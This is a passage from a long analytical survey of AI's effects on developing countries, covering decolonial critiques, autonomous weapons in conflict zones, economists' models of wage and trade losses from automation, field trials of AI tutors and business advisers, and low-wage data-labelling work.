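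"Decolonial AI" (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) sorts harms into three forms. Algorithmic oppression is the unjust subordination of one group to another through automated systems. Exploitation is taking advantage of people, often those already marginalised, for lopsided gain. Dispossession happens when rules concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority. The paper identifies five "sites of coloniality" within these forms.

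| Form | Site | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression | Algorithmic decision systems | Predictive policing in Delhi |
| Exploitation | Ghost workers | Low-paid people who label data in countries with few labour laws |
| Exploitation | Beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica's election work in Nigeria and Kenya |
| Dispossession | National policies and AI governance | A declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit |
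| Dispossession | International social development | AI projects that outsiders design for poor communities |

Beta-testing means trying out an early version of a product on real users. Mohamed and colleagues connect it with "ethics dumping", in which companies or researchers export practices that would be unlawful or unacceptable at home to places with weaker protection. They write that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, developed its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. The company chose these countries partly for their weaker data protection laws. Nigeria's election fits this sequence, but Kenya's took place nine months after the American election in which the company worked for Donald Trump. The company's earlier work in Kenya, in 2013, would fit better. Mohamed and colleagues still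 ask a good question about why the company's methods caused an international scandal only after they had affected Western democracies.

The G20 example is a declaration supporting the free movement of data across borders. Free movement suits countries whose companies can turn data into products, while others may prefer to require local storage or bargain over access. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign. Mohamed and colleagues take this as evidence that the drafters had not represented those countries' interests. It is also evidence that large developing countries can refuse, as Brazil and Egypt did over nuclear inspections. Smaller countries may have less choice. The article quotes a forecast by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that most developing countries would have to become economic dependents of either China or the United States, depending on which supplied their AI software.

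### The Asilomar principles and the first targets of new weapons

Mohamed and colleagues' main criticism of work on extreme risks concerns the Asilomar principles. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, company leaders and scholars at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

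According to Mohamed and colleagues, the principles focused on lethal autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. They object that the principles did not reflect the fact that security risks reach conflict zones in developing countries first. They also object that the drafters did not consider whose values the principles represented, or how inequality would affect who benefited and who bore the risks.

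This description of the principles is too narrow. Only one concerns autonomous weapons, and about half a dozen concern very advanced AI. Others cover privacy, transparency in court decisions and shared prosperity, and Jobin and colleagues list Asilomar among the guidelines that call for AI to benefit "as many people as possible". The charge of omission is accurate, though, because none of the principles mentions poorer countries or addresses who will face a danger first. The principle on weapons calls only for avoiding an arms race, so a country that held the only autonomous weapons could use them in Somalia or Yemen without breaking it.

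Mohamed and colleagues took the point about conflict zones from a 2019 paper by Garcia. He made the case again in *Killed by algorithms*, an essay published by Beyond the Horizon and written while he was based in Guinea. Garcia starts from the great-power rivalry that concerned Dafoe, but asks where its weapons will be used. Special forces will be among the first units to receive military AI, and they often operate covertly in unstable regions. An attack does less political damage to a government that risks none of its own soldiers, especially when the opponent cannot strike back. Garcia therefore thought small wars in poor countries were a more immediate danger than a war between the United States and China.

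The best early evidence for Garcia's view comes from Libya. Singh and Vale's *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* cites a 2021 report by UN experts that drones able to "fire, forget and find" had attacked retreating soldiers and supply convoys there. The experts did not make clear whether the drones had chosen their targets by themselves. The drones were made in Turkey, a middle-income member of NATO, and fought for Libya's internationally recognised government, so this was not a simple case of the North attacking the South. Much of the paper's other evidence concerns American drones with human pilots, which killed many civilians but were not autonomous. Since 2022 the largest testing ground for AI-guided drones has been Ukraine, in the kind of intense war between large armies that Garcia considered less pressing. He was probably right that people far from the leading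 laboratories would face these weapons first, but a country's wealth and colonial history are imperfect guides to whether the weapons will be used there.

### Does "colonial" explain more than "unequal"?

Several writers applied the colonial comparison to data. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies now appropriate human life, in the form of data, much as empires appropriated land and labour. They call this data colonialism. For example, a person who installs a free app accepts terms that few people read. The company records where the person goes and whom they know, and uses the records to sell advertising or train software. Couldry and Mejias compare those terms with the Requerimiento, a declaration made by Spanish conquerors. Before taking people's land, the conquerors read it to them in Spanish, which they could not understand. Couldry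 and Mejias claim that both the terms and the declaration serve to dispossess people, though not that apps are as violent as conquest.

The comparison between taking data and taking land has a flaw that matters for policy. A farmer who loses land can no longer farm it, but a person whose data a company copies still has the data. The harm lies in lost privacy, what others can do with the information, and who profits from it. Returning land restores what the owner lost. Deleting data would not give anyone a share of the profits, though a tax or a right to use the pooled data might.

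The Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte argues that treating everything as data imposes one way of knowing the world and pushes out the others. An aid programme that selects recipients from their phone records, for instance, will miss a poor widow who has no phone, although her neighbours know she needs help. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, wrote in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported systems hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. Her claim about industry is close to Frank's distrust of "relations of diffusion" with rich countries, and economists could test it.

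All these arguments raise the question of whether calling a harm colonial explains anything that calling it unequal does not. In the case of Kenya's digital identity scheme, it does. Registration required existing documents, which many Nubians had trouble getting. Nubians descend from Sudanese soldiers whom the British brought to Kenya, and after independence officials continued to treat them as foreigners and to vet them before issuing identity cards. Someone who knew this colonial history might have predicted which group the scheme would shut out, which they could not have done from knowing only that Kenya was unequal.

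Other cases fit less well. Mohamed and colleagues include prison labour among their examples of cheap data labelling, but the article they cite describes prisons in Finland, a rich country that never had an overseas empire. Prisoners' labour is cheap because they have little bargaining power. They also list Aadhaar, India's national identity system, among the algorithmic systems that raise human rights concerns, but India's own government built it. Their definition excludes very little, because it counts any structural inequality that a writer can place in a history of colonialism as a site of coloniality. Most poor countries were once colonies, so almost any inequality in them qualifies. Sanjaya Lall's complaint about dependency theory applies here too, because a useful concept has to pick out something absent elsewhere.

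Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that splitting the world into metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to crude pairs such as "West and the rest". They also warn against grand histories of injustice and speaking on behalf of the oppressed. They recommend combining decolonial theory with economic analysis and other approaches, though they do little economic analysis themselves. The framework is most useful as a source of questions about a particular country's past. To explain more generally who gains from AI, it would need comparisons between former colonies and similarly poor countries that were never colonised, which none of these writers made.

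### Present harm as existential risk

Singh and Vale, doctoral researchers at Edinburgh and Leiden, challenged the idea of catastrophic risk more directly than the other critics. In a series on the vocabulary of AI published by the AI Now Institute in New York, they argued that people in the Global South already face military, economic and environmental risks from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that worry writers such as Bostrom.

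Singh and Vale reached this conclusion by separating a hazard from a society's exposure and vulnerability to it. An earthquake that cracks walls in Tokyo can flatten a city with weaker buildings. Similarly, losing an export industry might cause a recession in a country with unemployment insurance but threaten the survival of people without it. Singh and Vale took this distinction from Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, existential risk researchers who had argued in 2018 that their field paid too much attention to sudden events such as asteroid impacts and too little to slower processes that weaken societies.

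Singh and Vale illustrated the economic danger with call centres in countries such as the Philippines. They cited a press estimate that chatbot use had risen from less than 10 per cent of the time before the pandemic to almost 25 per cent, and could reach 35 per cent by the end of 2021. They expected many people to lose their incomes, but the Philippine industry employed more people three years later. Slower growth can still hurt a country that counts on new jobs. The environmental danger comes from mining the minerals in computers and from discarded equipment, much of which ends up in countries such as Ghana and India. These harms are real, but Singh and Vale did not estimate how much of the mining or waste was due to AI rather than phones, televisions and other electronics.

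Whether these harms are existential depends on the definition. In a 2013 paper that Singh and Vale cite, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically ruin its prospects. Mass unemployment in Manila meets neither condition. Neither does the destruction of an entire people, though it is among the worst crimes imaginable, if the rest of humanity survives and can still flourish.

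Singh and Vale's best answer uses one of Bostrom's own categories. Bostrom counted "flawed realization" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale suggest that avoiding dangerous superintelligence at the price of ecological collapse and widespread misery should count as one. It could if the misery were permanent. If a few countries or companies controlled machines that did all valuable work, and everyone else had lost any means of bargaining for a share, the outcome would fit the category. It would also resemble the concentration of power that Dafoe feared. But Singh and Vale do not show that present harms are leading to such an outcome, and poverty has often proved reversible, as in South Korea.

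A moral disagreement underlies the argument about the word. People who give possible lives in the distant future the same weight as present ones will rank extinction far above any regional disaster, because the number of future lives could be enormous. That ranking can reasonably be reversed by people who think we owe more to those already alive. Singh and Vale say little about this disagreement. They accuse Bostrom of valuing the future as a chance to keep accumulating capital, which is unfair because his case rests on the value of future lives.

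They had a practical reason to want the word, because research money is limited and the choice of agenda affects which problems get studied. They cite the researcher Karin Kuhlemann, who observed that people prefer "sexy" risks, which are easy to picture, arrive suddenly and belong to one recognised group of experts. Electronic waste has none of these features. This preference may help explain why some dangers get more attention than others, but it does not show that the popular ones are unreal or overfunded.

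### Participation without power

Png accepted that international bodies had begun to invite people from the Global South, but questioned what the invitations achieved. She borrowed the phrase "paradox of participation" from a 1999 paper by Frances Cleaver on development projects, one of the few times the critics drew directly on development studies. Cleaver had found little evidence that participation improved life for the most vulnerable people over the long term. Png argued that inclusion in AI governance can coexist with the same structural harms. For example, a forum could fly ten African delegates to Geneva, record their comments and report that a quarter of its speakers were African, while the same secretariat still set the agenda, controlled the budget and drafted the final text.

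One of the three roles Png proposes for participants from the Global South is to challenge rules and institutions that exclude people. Her example is again Kenya's identity scheme, which the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took to court. In January 2020 the High Court barred the government from collecting DNA and precise home locations, and required a proper legal framework before the scheme went ahead. The case supports Png's claim that local organisations can identify harms and obtain remedies. It also shows, as she acknowledges, that their opponent may be a Southern government.

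Another role is to interpret harm. Png notes that South Africa's smart identity card reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to classify people by race. A designer in California would probably test such a card for security and cost, but might not consider what it means to the people who carry it.

The remaining role Png identifies is to supply other ways of governing. Some work inside existing institutions, such as the participatory budgeting that lets Brazilian citizens decide on public spending. Others work outside them, through coalitions of Southern states such as the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement. In 2020, Mejias proposed a technology movement modelled on the Non-Aligned Movement. Png also includes free software and communities that own their data.

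Png counts the size of these coalitions, about two-thirds of the UN's members, as an advantage. She does not discuss the Group of 77's failure to win its code on technology transfer, despite a similar majority in the 1970s. The coalition's members may also want different things from AI. A July 2026 report from Fudan University distinguishes the development-first approach of most African Union members from that of India and Brazil, which want more control over technology and its rules.

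The paradox is difficult to test, because a critic can call any form of participation superficial. Better measures would be whether Southern delegates could add an item to the agenda, block a clause or direct some of the money. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, suggests that the complaint persists after many more meetings. It argues that the growing number of high-level AI events has led to a framework that marginalises many developing countries' priorities, though it praises India's 2026 summit for showing how to put those priorities at the centre.

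### From critique to policy

Mohamed and colleagues wrote mainly for people who build AI. They offer "tactics", which they say do not lead to a conclusive solution. They ask developers to adopt a critical technical practice, the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea of questioning the assumptions behind a system while building it instead of adding an ethics review at the end. They also recommend "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. In one of their examples, users exposed faults in software that scored online comments for toxicity, and the developers documented the faults and improved later versions.

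Their last tactic is to build political communities based on solidarity instead of charity. One of the groups they name is the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers that Mohamed helped to found. This tactic may be the closest to the research on catching up, since people who train and meet regularly add to a country's ability to absorb technology. But the article offers little help to a finance minister deciding whether to build a data centre or pay for foreign cloud services.

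Png gets closer to economic policy. She explains that many Southern countries have no local point where internet providers can connect to the large platforms' delivery networks. Providers therefore pay more to fetch content from abroad, while data that earn money flow out of the country. A government or regional body could respond by building exchange points. Png suggests training and shared guidelines in regional patent offices to address patents that obstruct technology transfer. She also draws on the development scholar Padmashree Gehl Sampath, whose *Governing artificial intelligence in an age of inequality* (2021) links AI to privacy and industrialisation. Sampath argues that demand in Northern markets, not the Southern producer, determines the price of exports, which is similar to Prebisch's argument. Png does not say which industries a country should support or how it should fund that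 support.

Heath (2020), in *AI and the Global South*, summarises a chapter in which the Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun examines four cases of harm and proposes applying international human rights law to them. Most governments have already accepted that law, so applying it does not require a new treaty. It is better suited to cases where a state violates people's privacy, such as the Kenyan case, than to complaints about prices or ownership.

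In the second half of 2021, a working group of 21 experts convened by Initiate and the Paris Peace Forum moved from criticizing extraction to demanding fair economic benefits and real protection for societies in the Global South. The two organizations reasoned that these societies are entitled to both because the Global South supplies much of the data and raw materials for AI. Putting this principle into practice requires a rate of payment, someone to collect the money and a rule for dividing it between countries.

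Some of the most concrete proposals came later, in Garcia's *Technology for Whom and for What?* (2025). He suggested multilaterally controlled cloud services or supercomputers that scientists from developing countries could use, and international programmes to promote peaceful uses of AI and spread the technology. He also wanted foreign ministries to appoint technology ambassadors. He cautioned that catching up through huge investments "is not for everyone" and advised governments to start with small projects. A decolonial critique can therefore lead to policy, but it needed additions from diplomacy and development planning.

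### Exclusion, extraction and proliferation

Mohamed and colleagues use "proliferation" to mean the growing number of national AI policies, and Png uses it for the spread of AI systems in general. Neither they nor Singh and Vale accuse AI governance researchers of treating the spread of AI to poorer countries as proliferation, and none of them discusses Dafoe's agenda.

The closest statement comes from Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. *The evolution of disruptive technologies* (2021) cites the non-proliferation system for weapons and sensitive technologies and the permanent members of the UN Security Council as examples of how power becomes concentrated. It predicts that military AI will open an "insurmountable gap" between the leading powers and peripheral countries. It criticizes states and treaties, not what the Oxford researchers wrote.

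Garcia himself uses "proliferation" in its security sense. He fears that "uncontrolled proliferation" could put autonomous weapons in the hands of insurgents and extremists. In the same essay he insists that AI must be available in all countries for peaceful purposes. He combines limits on weapons with a right to civilian technology, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and shows that people can worry about proliferation without having to support withholding AI from poorer countries.

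Some critics have the opposite worry about diffusion and, like Frank, fear for the recipients. IE University's *Re-Balancing Power to Ensure Digital Rights* describes a "proliferation of AI systems in the Global South" that mainly benefits Northern companies, and Birhane writes of an algorithmic invasion of Africa.

The critics object to exclusion and extraction, which can call for different remedies. Any good medical model would reduce the exclusion of the hospital in Malawi, including one that a foreign company runs on its own computers. But that service may add to extraction, because patients' data would leave the country and the hospital would depend on the company's prices. An open-weight model on the hospital's own server would largely address both complaints, but that arrangement worries the security official most.

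## Economists on whether AI closes the route to catching up, from 2017

South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through exports, starting with textiles and simple electronics that cheap labour could produce, and China followed on a much larger scale. A machine that does the same work for less would undercut low-wage workers even if nobody in their country bought one.

### Factory jobs that peak early

Dani Rodrik documented a related problem in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2015), before most economists paid attention to AI. As a country gets richer, manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises, peaks and then falls as people move into services. Rodrik used data on 42 countries from about 1950 to the early 2010s and found that the peak was coming earlier and at a lower level. In Britain, Sweden and Italy it came at an income of about $14,000 per person in 1990 dollars. In India and many sub-Saharan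 countries it seems to have come at about $700. He identified those peaks by eye, but a regression also showed that countries since 1990 had reached the peak at about a third of the earlier income.

Rodrik thought automation explained much of the loss of factory jobs in rich countries, but he doubted that it worked the same way in poorer ones. A small country sells at world prices, so it should gain sales and jobs when its own factories become more efficient. It is harmed when the world price falls faster than its factories improve. If a Ghanaian shirt factory becomes 2 per cent more efficient each year while foreign competitors push the price of shirts down by 4 per cent, it still falls behind. The regional pattern fits this explanation. Latin America did worst, while Asian countries, many of them strong exporters of manufactures, largely avoided the losses.

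Factories matter because they can employ large numbers of people straight from the countryside and still raise productivity quickly. Rodrik doubted that services could do both. Software and finance need skilled staff, while shops and hairdressers can grow only as fast as their customers' incomes. His data ended too early to settle Africa's prospects, and in 2022 Hagen Kruse and colleagues reported that manufacturing's share of jobs had begun to rise again in many sub-Saharan countries, though mostly in small, unregistered firms.

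### How better machines can make a country poorer

Anton Korinek, who later contributed to the 2021 list of research ideas, and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the World Bank, wrote about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They argued that a government could often tax the winners from new technology and compensate the losers. In February 2021 they considered winners and losers who live in different countries. No government can tax Californians to compensate Filipinos, and transfers between countries are voluntary and small.

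Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, used a simple model to show how a whole country could lose. In the model, the world makes one product from capital, K, and labour, L, with output equal to K^α × L^(1−α). Capital therefore earns a share α of world income, and labour earns the rest. The developing country has only labour to sell. An invention then lets machines take over some tasks, which raises α. Companies adopt it only if capital is plentiful enough, relative to labour, to make it profitable.

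The invention pushes wages up by increasing world output, but pushes them down by reducing labour's share of that output. The table shows the result when labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, with capital per worker measured in multiples of the level at which the invention just breaks even.

| Capital per worker | Change in world output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7% | −11% |
| 6.2 | +20% | none |
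| 10 | +26% | +5% |

In the top row, the world gets richer while a country that relies on labour for its income becomes 11 per cent poorer. In the bottom row, workers are so scarce that they gain despite receiving a smaller share of income. The model shows that a loss is possible, but it doesn't establish which row describes the real economy.

The fall in wages may also be temporary. Higher profits encourage investment, and more machines per worker raise wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and the return on capital settles back to its old level, workers end up better off than before. But production also needs land and minerals, which people cannot make more of. If these are scarce enough, their owners may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off.

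### A call centre in Manila

A call centre shows how the advantage can disappear. Suppose an American company receives a million ten-minute customer calls a month. An agent costs $24 an hour in Ohio and $6 in Manila, or $4 and $1 a call. Running a separate site in Manila costs another $500,000 a month for managers, secure connections and travel. The company then buys software that tries to handle every call, at 25 cents each, and passes on those it cannot resolve.

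| | Total cost with agents in Ohio | Total cost with agents in Manila | Saving from using Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $4.00m | $1.50m | $2.50m |
| AI resolves 80% of calls | $1.05m | $0.95m | $0.10m |
| AI resolves 90% of calls | $0.65m | $0.85m | −$0.20m |

Agents in Manila cost a quarter as much as those in Ohio in every row. But once the software resolves more than five calls in six, too few calls are left for the saving to cover the cost of the Manila site, so the company moves them to Ohio. Manila's monthly wages from this contract fall from $1 million to $200,000 and then to zero.

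The agents could offer to work for less. To match the software at 25 cents a call, an agent who handles six calls an hour would have to accept $1.50 an hour instead of $6. The Philippines would then have to sell four times as many hours of work to buy the same imported wheat. This is a fall in the terms of trade, which Prebisch described for coffee and copper. It can harm people who have never worked in a call centre, because the country has less foreign currency to pay for fuel, medicine and machinery.

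The example leaves out two things that could save the jobs. Companies may offer much more customer service if it becomes cheaper. If the number of calls grew fivefold, agents would have as much work at 80 per cent automation as before. Software can also help agents instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. The Philippine outsourcing industry has kept growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025.

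### Oil, superstar firms and private knowledge

*Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, a broader paper that Korinek and Stiglitz published in June 2021 with Martin Schindler of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that AI may also reduce demand for natural resources, for example by making transport more efficient. If oil exporters receive 30 per cent of a world income of 100, and an invention raises world income to 105 but cuts their share to 25 per cent, their income falls from 30 to about 26. Using less oil would benefit the climate, but a country that buys its food with oil money may be unable to replace the income. Exporters of the metals used in chips and batteries could gain.

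Markets in which the winner takes nearly everything pose a further danger. Dafoe had explained in 2018 why a few AI companies might capture most of the profits, and Korinek and colleagues added that a few "superstar countries" could similarly collect income from everyone else. They also expected AI to make catching up harder, because private companies hold much of the knowledge about it, whereas governments had paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies and let anyone use it. The economists thought this might even reverse the long decline in the time that technologies take to reach poorer countries.

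That forecast has proved inaccurate about the use of AI, but less so about its production. Dennis, Manning and colleagues noted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and a version of Meta's downloadable model Llama were available in most countries by early 2025. But UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, calculated in 2025 that 100 companies, mainly American and Chinese, accounted for 40 per cent of the world's corporate spending on research and development.

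Losing export jobs will hurt more in countries with growing populations. In China the number of people of working age is falling, so many workers replaced by machines can retire. Many African countries have to add jobs every year just to keep the same share of people in work.

### What governments could do

In domestic policy, Korinek and colleagues wanted governments to shift taxes from wages towards land, pollution and monopoly profits. Poorer countries struggle to collect taxes because so many people work informally, but digital payments could help, since a ride-hailing app records every trip and cash taxi fares are hard to trace. The economists preferred spending on schools, clinics and roads to cash payments for everyone, because such projects employ people with few qualifications and leave something useful behind. They thought a worldwide basic income was the fairest scheme in principle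 but unrealistic for now.

They also advised governments to choose technologies that create work. A health ministry might buy software that helps nurses examine more patients, and a tax authority might stop subsidising machines that replace cashiers. Instead of factory-led growth, they suggested a mix of better farming, tourism, health care and exported services, including call centres and image labelling for AI systems. They admitted that companies can often automate the services they find easiest to send abroad.

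Their international proposals resemble the 1970s demands for a new economic order. They wanted a formula to divide multinational companies' taxable profits between countries, a minimum tax on those companies, and patents that expire sooner in poorer countries. Shorter patents there would cost inventors little, because inventors earn most of their money in rich countries. Developing countries could also set up a joint competition authority, since one small government could hardly discipline a company worth more than its national output.

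Rich countries defeated similar proposals in the 1980s. The economists hoped for a better result this time because governments had not yet settled the rules for AI, and because rich countries had an interest in preventing a backlash against globalisation. Neither reason gives the Group of 77 the bargaining power it lacked in 1985. The joint authority is the most practical of these proposals because developing countries could create it without anyone else's consent. Its members would still have to resist separate offers from the companies it regulated.

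### Development economics inside the field

Korinek was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) when he wrote these papers, and the centre lists both *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* and *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* as its own research. The early field therefore did not ignore development economics altogether. By 2021 GovAI, the group critics most often accuse of doing so, had put its name to a detailed study of how AI could make poor countries poorer, co-written by a former World Bank chief economist.

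In the GovAI webinar *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, Stiglitz argued that growth through manufactured exports might be ending, and that moving all of China's factory jobs to Africa would hardly change employment there. The second point is an exaggeration. China has roughly 100 million factory workers and Africa's labour force is about 500 million, so the move could employ around a fifth of it.

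The papers came three years after Dafoe's agenda and do not fill the gap in it. They also remained a small part of GovAI's output. GovAI's 2021 annual review lists 24 publications, and only one has economic development in its title. Others concern Chinese influence on technical standards, crisis bargaining between states and the Baruch Plan.

Later work on AI governance seems to have made little use of the research. In a 2025 GovAI report on sharing AI's benefits between countries, Dennis and colleagues cite the three economists as one of two sources for the possibility that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but they do not rely on the model of wages and trade when they introduce their own proposals. Some of the ideas reached the report through Katya Klinova, who helped write it and had written with Korinek about shared prosperity in 2021. RePEc, an index of economics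 research, lists studies of renewable energy in Asia and robots in foreign-owned firms among the papers citing *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. It would miss many governance reports, so this is only a rough guide.

### Leapfrogging and cheap expertise

Other economists expect AI to help poorer countries more than it hurts them. One reason is leapfrogging, in which a latecomer skips a technology that rich countries paid heavily to build. Many African countries adopted mobile phones without laying telephone lines to most homes. Experts are also scarce there, and training enough doctors, teachers and agronomists takes decades. If software can supply part of their knowledge for a few cents, a village may get some of the benefit without waiting decades for more experts.

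The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes this case for what it calls "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. In a similar effort in 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to help them decide when to plant. The World Bank advises countries to adopt such tools, adapt them to local languages and needs, and gradually build the skills to do more. It also warns them against depending on a single supplier, which echoes Cardoso and Faletto's work on dependency.

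According to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), the World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. The claim would be far-fetched as a forecast of income, because an economy growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies its income sevenfold in a century, and matching that in ten years would take growth of about 22 per cent a year. It is more believable for particular services, such as reading X-rays in a district that has no radiologist.

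### Tutors, business advice and medical notes

Field experiments give the best evidence on cheap expertise, and their results are mixed. In 2025, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank published a randomised trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school pupils used a chatbot, with a teacher's guidance, in after-school English sessions for six weeks. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of pupils outside the programme, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 59 per cent of the comparison group. This is a large gain for six weeks, but the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of more teaching time.

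Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested AI business advice with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half received a standard guide, and the others could ask an AI adviser questions on WhatsApp. After five months the adviser had made no difference on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. The struggling owners had asked about harder problems. Advice is also harder to judge and carry out without money or experience, so absorptive capacity matters for small businesses too.

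The Nigerian pupils who started ahead gained more, whereas in the Philippine call centres beginners gained more. The type of task may explain the difference. A call-centre agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question and learns within minutes whether it worked. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask, and may wait months to find out whether the answer was good. In the Kenyan clinics, too, the model improved the officers' notes and treatment plans without clearly improving their patients' health. If this explanation is right, AI will help inexperienced people most where someone has organised the work around it, and poorer countries have fewer employers who can do that.

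### Use, jobs and growth by 2026

Most people in the poorest countries have yet to use these tools. Yan Liu and colleagues at the World Bank estimated in 2025 that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Only about a third of people in low-income countries are online, so that is roughly two people in a thousand. Microsoft's estimate of use across the whole Global South, which includes large middle-income countries such as Brazil, is much higher, at 14.1 per cent of working-age people in the second half of 2025, compared with 24.7 per cent in the Global North. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months, but use had grown at about the same rate in both groups.

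Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect look better for poorer countries, as the World Bank figures that IANS reported show.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Much of this apparent safety comes from poverty, because a chatbot cannot replace people who hoe maize or sell fruit by the road. The figures also cover only existing jobs, so they leave out the loss that worries Rodrik and Korinek most, which is the factories and call centres that companies never open abroad because using machines in their own countries costs less.

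The people who stand to lose may also feel the effects first. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank studied 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026). They found that in poorer countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, so employers can replace them fairly soon, while many of the workers AI could help lack a reliable connection.

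World Bank economists reported in October 2025 that online advertisements in South Asia for the jobs AI could most easily replace had fallen by about 20 per cent, relative to other jobs, since the release of ChatGPT. Technology companies everywhere were hiring less after the pandemic boom, which may account for part of the fall. Advertisements are an early indicator of displacement, because a company can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone.

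Nobody has yet measured AI's effect on growth in a low-income country, so economists rely on projections. In December 2025, the UN Development Programme estimated that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but warned of a "great divergence" between countries that are ready for it and those that are not. Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF modelled the world economy, with AI's effect depending on the kinds of work people do, how well prepared the country is, and its access to data and technology. In their 2025 results, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrowed the gap in the model but did not close it, because the work that AI helps with most makes up a smaller part of poorer economies.

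## Data work in low-wage countries, from 2017

AI also creates jobs in poorer countries, including data work, the human labour behind AI's training data. Korinek and colleagues counted image labelling, one kind of data work, among the services these countries might export. Kenya's president has promised a million jobs in computer-based services, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers.

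### Labelling, ranking and filtering

A car company that wants software to recognise pedestrians starts with hours of video. In each frame, a worker outlines and labels every person, vehicle and traffic light. The software learns from many thousands of these examples. About 49,000 people in 167 countries helped to label ImageNet, the collection of 14 million pictures behind the major advance in image recognition in 2012.

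To train chatbots, workers write good answers to sample questions, then rank several of the model's answers to the same question. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the chatbot until the second model gives its answers high scores. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for this in research it published in 2022. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Nineteen of the contractors replied to an OpenAI survey, and the largest groups among them were Filipinos and Bangladeshis.

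Other workers read or watch violent and sexual material and sort it by type, so that software can learn to detect it. Social media companies use moderators in a similar way to remove posts, and often hire them through the same outsourcing firms.

Some data work continues after a product is on sale. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri describe an Uber driver who shaves his beard. Uber's software can't match his selfie to the photograph on file, so it sends both pictures to a woman in Hyderabad, who must quickly decide whether they show the same man. If she gets it wrong, he may be unable to work that day. Gray and Suri, both at Microsoft Research, spent five years studying four platforms through surveys and interviews in India and the United States. They concluded that automation keeps creating such jobs, because as soon as software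 can do one task, companies attempt a harder one.

### How the work reaches a worker

A laboratory can hire an outsourcing firm, which employs people in an office and checks their work, or use an online platform, where people anywhere accept small tasks or bid for projects as independent contractors. *Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that monitors multinational companies, stresses that the technology company does not directly employ the workers in either case. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a union of African moderators and a Swiss non-profit traced work from 39 African countries to subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four in Africa.

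An important early study of platform work came from the same university as FHI. In *Digital labour and development*, Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta (2017) analysed records of 61,447 projects completed on one large platform in March 2013. They also interviewed 125 workers, and 27 officials, platform owners and others, in six countries in Africa and South-East Asia. A companion report from the Oxford Internet Institute added a survey of 456 workers. Work on the platform ranged from writing blog posts to developing software, so only some of it trained AI.

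Most buyers were in rich countries, while workers in India and the Philippines did much of the work. The platform had nine million registered workers and four million registered clients, and its workers could see how little people in other countries were charging. A Filipina assistant who had asked for $8 an hour found so few jobs that she cut her rate to $3.50. Many platforms probably had a similar surplus of workers. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) estimated in *How many online workers are there in the world?* that platforms had 163 million registered profiles, of which only about 14 million had ever obtained work.

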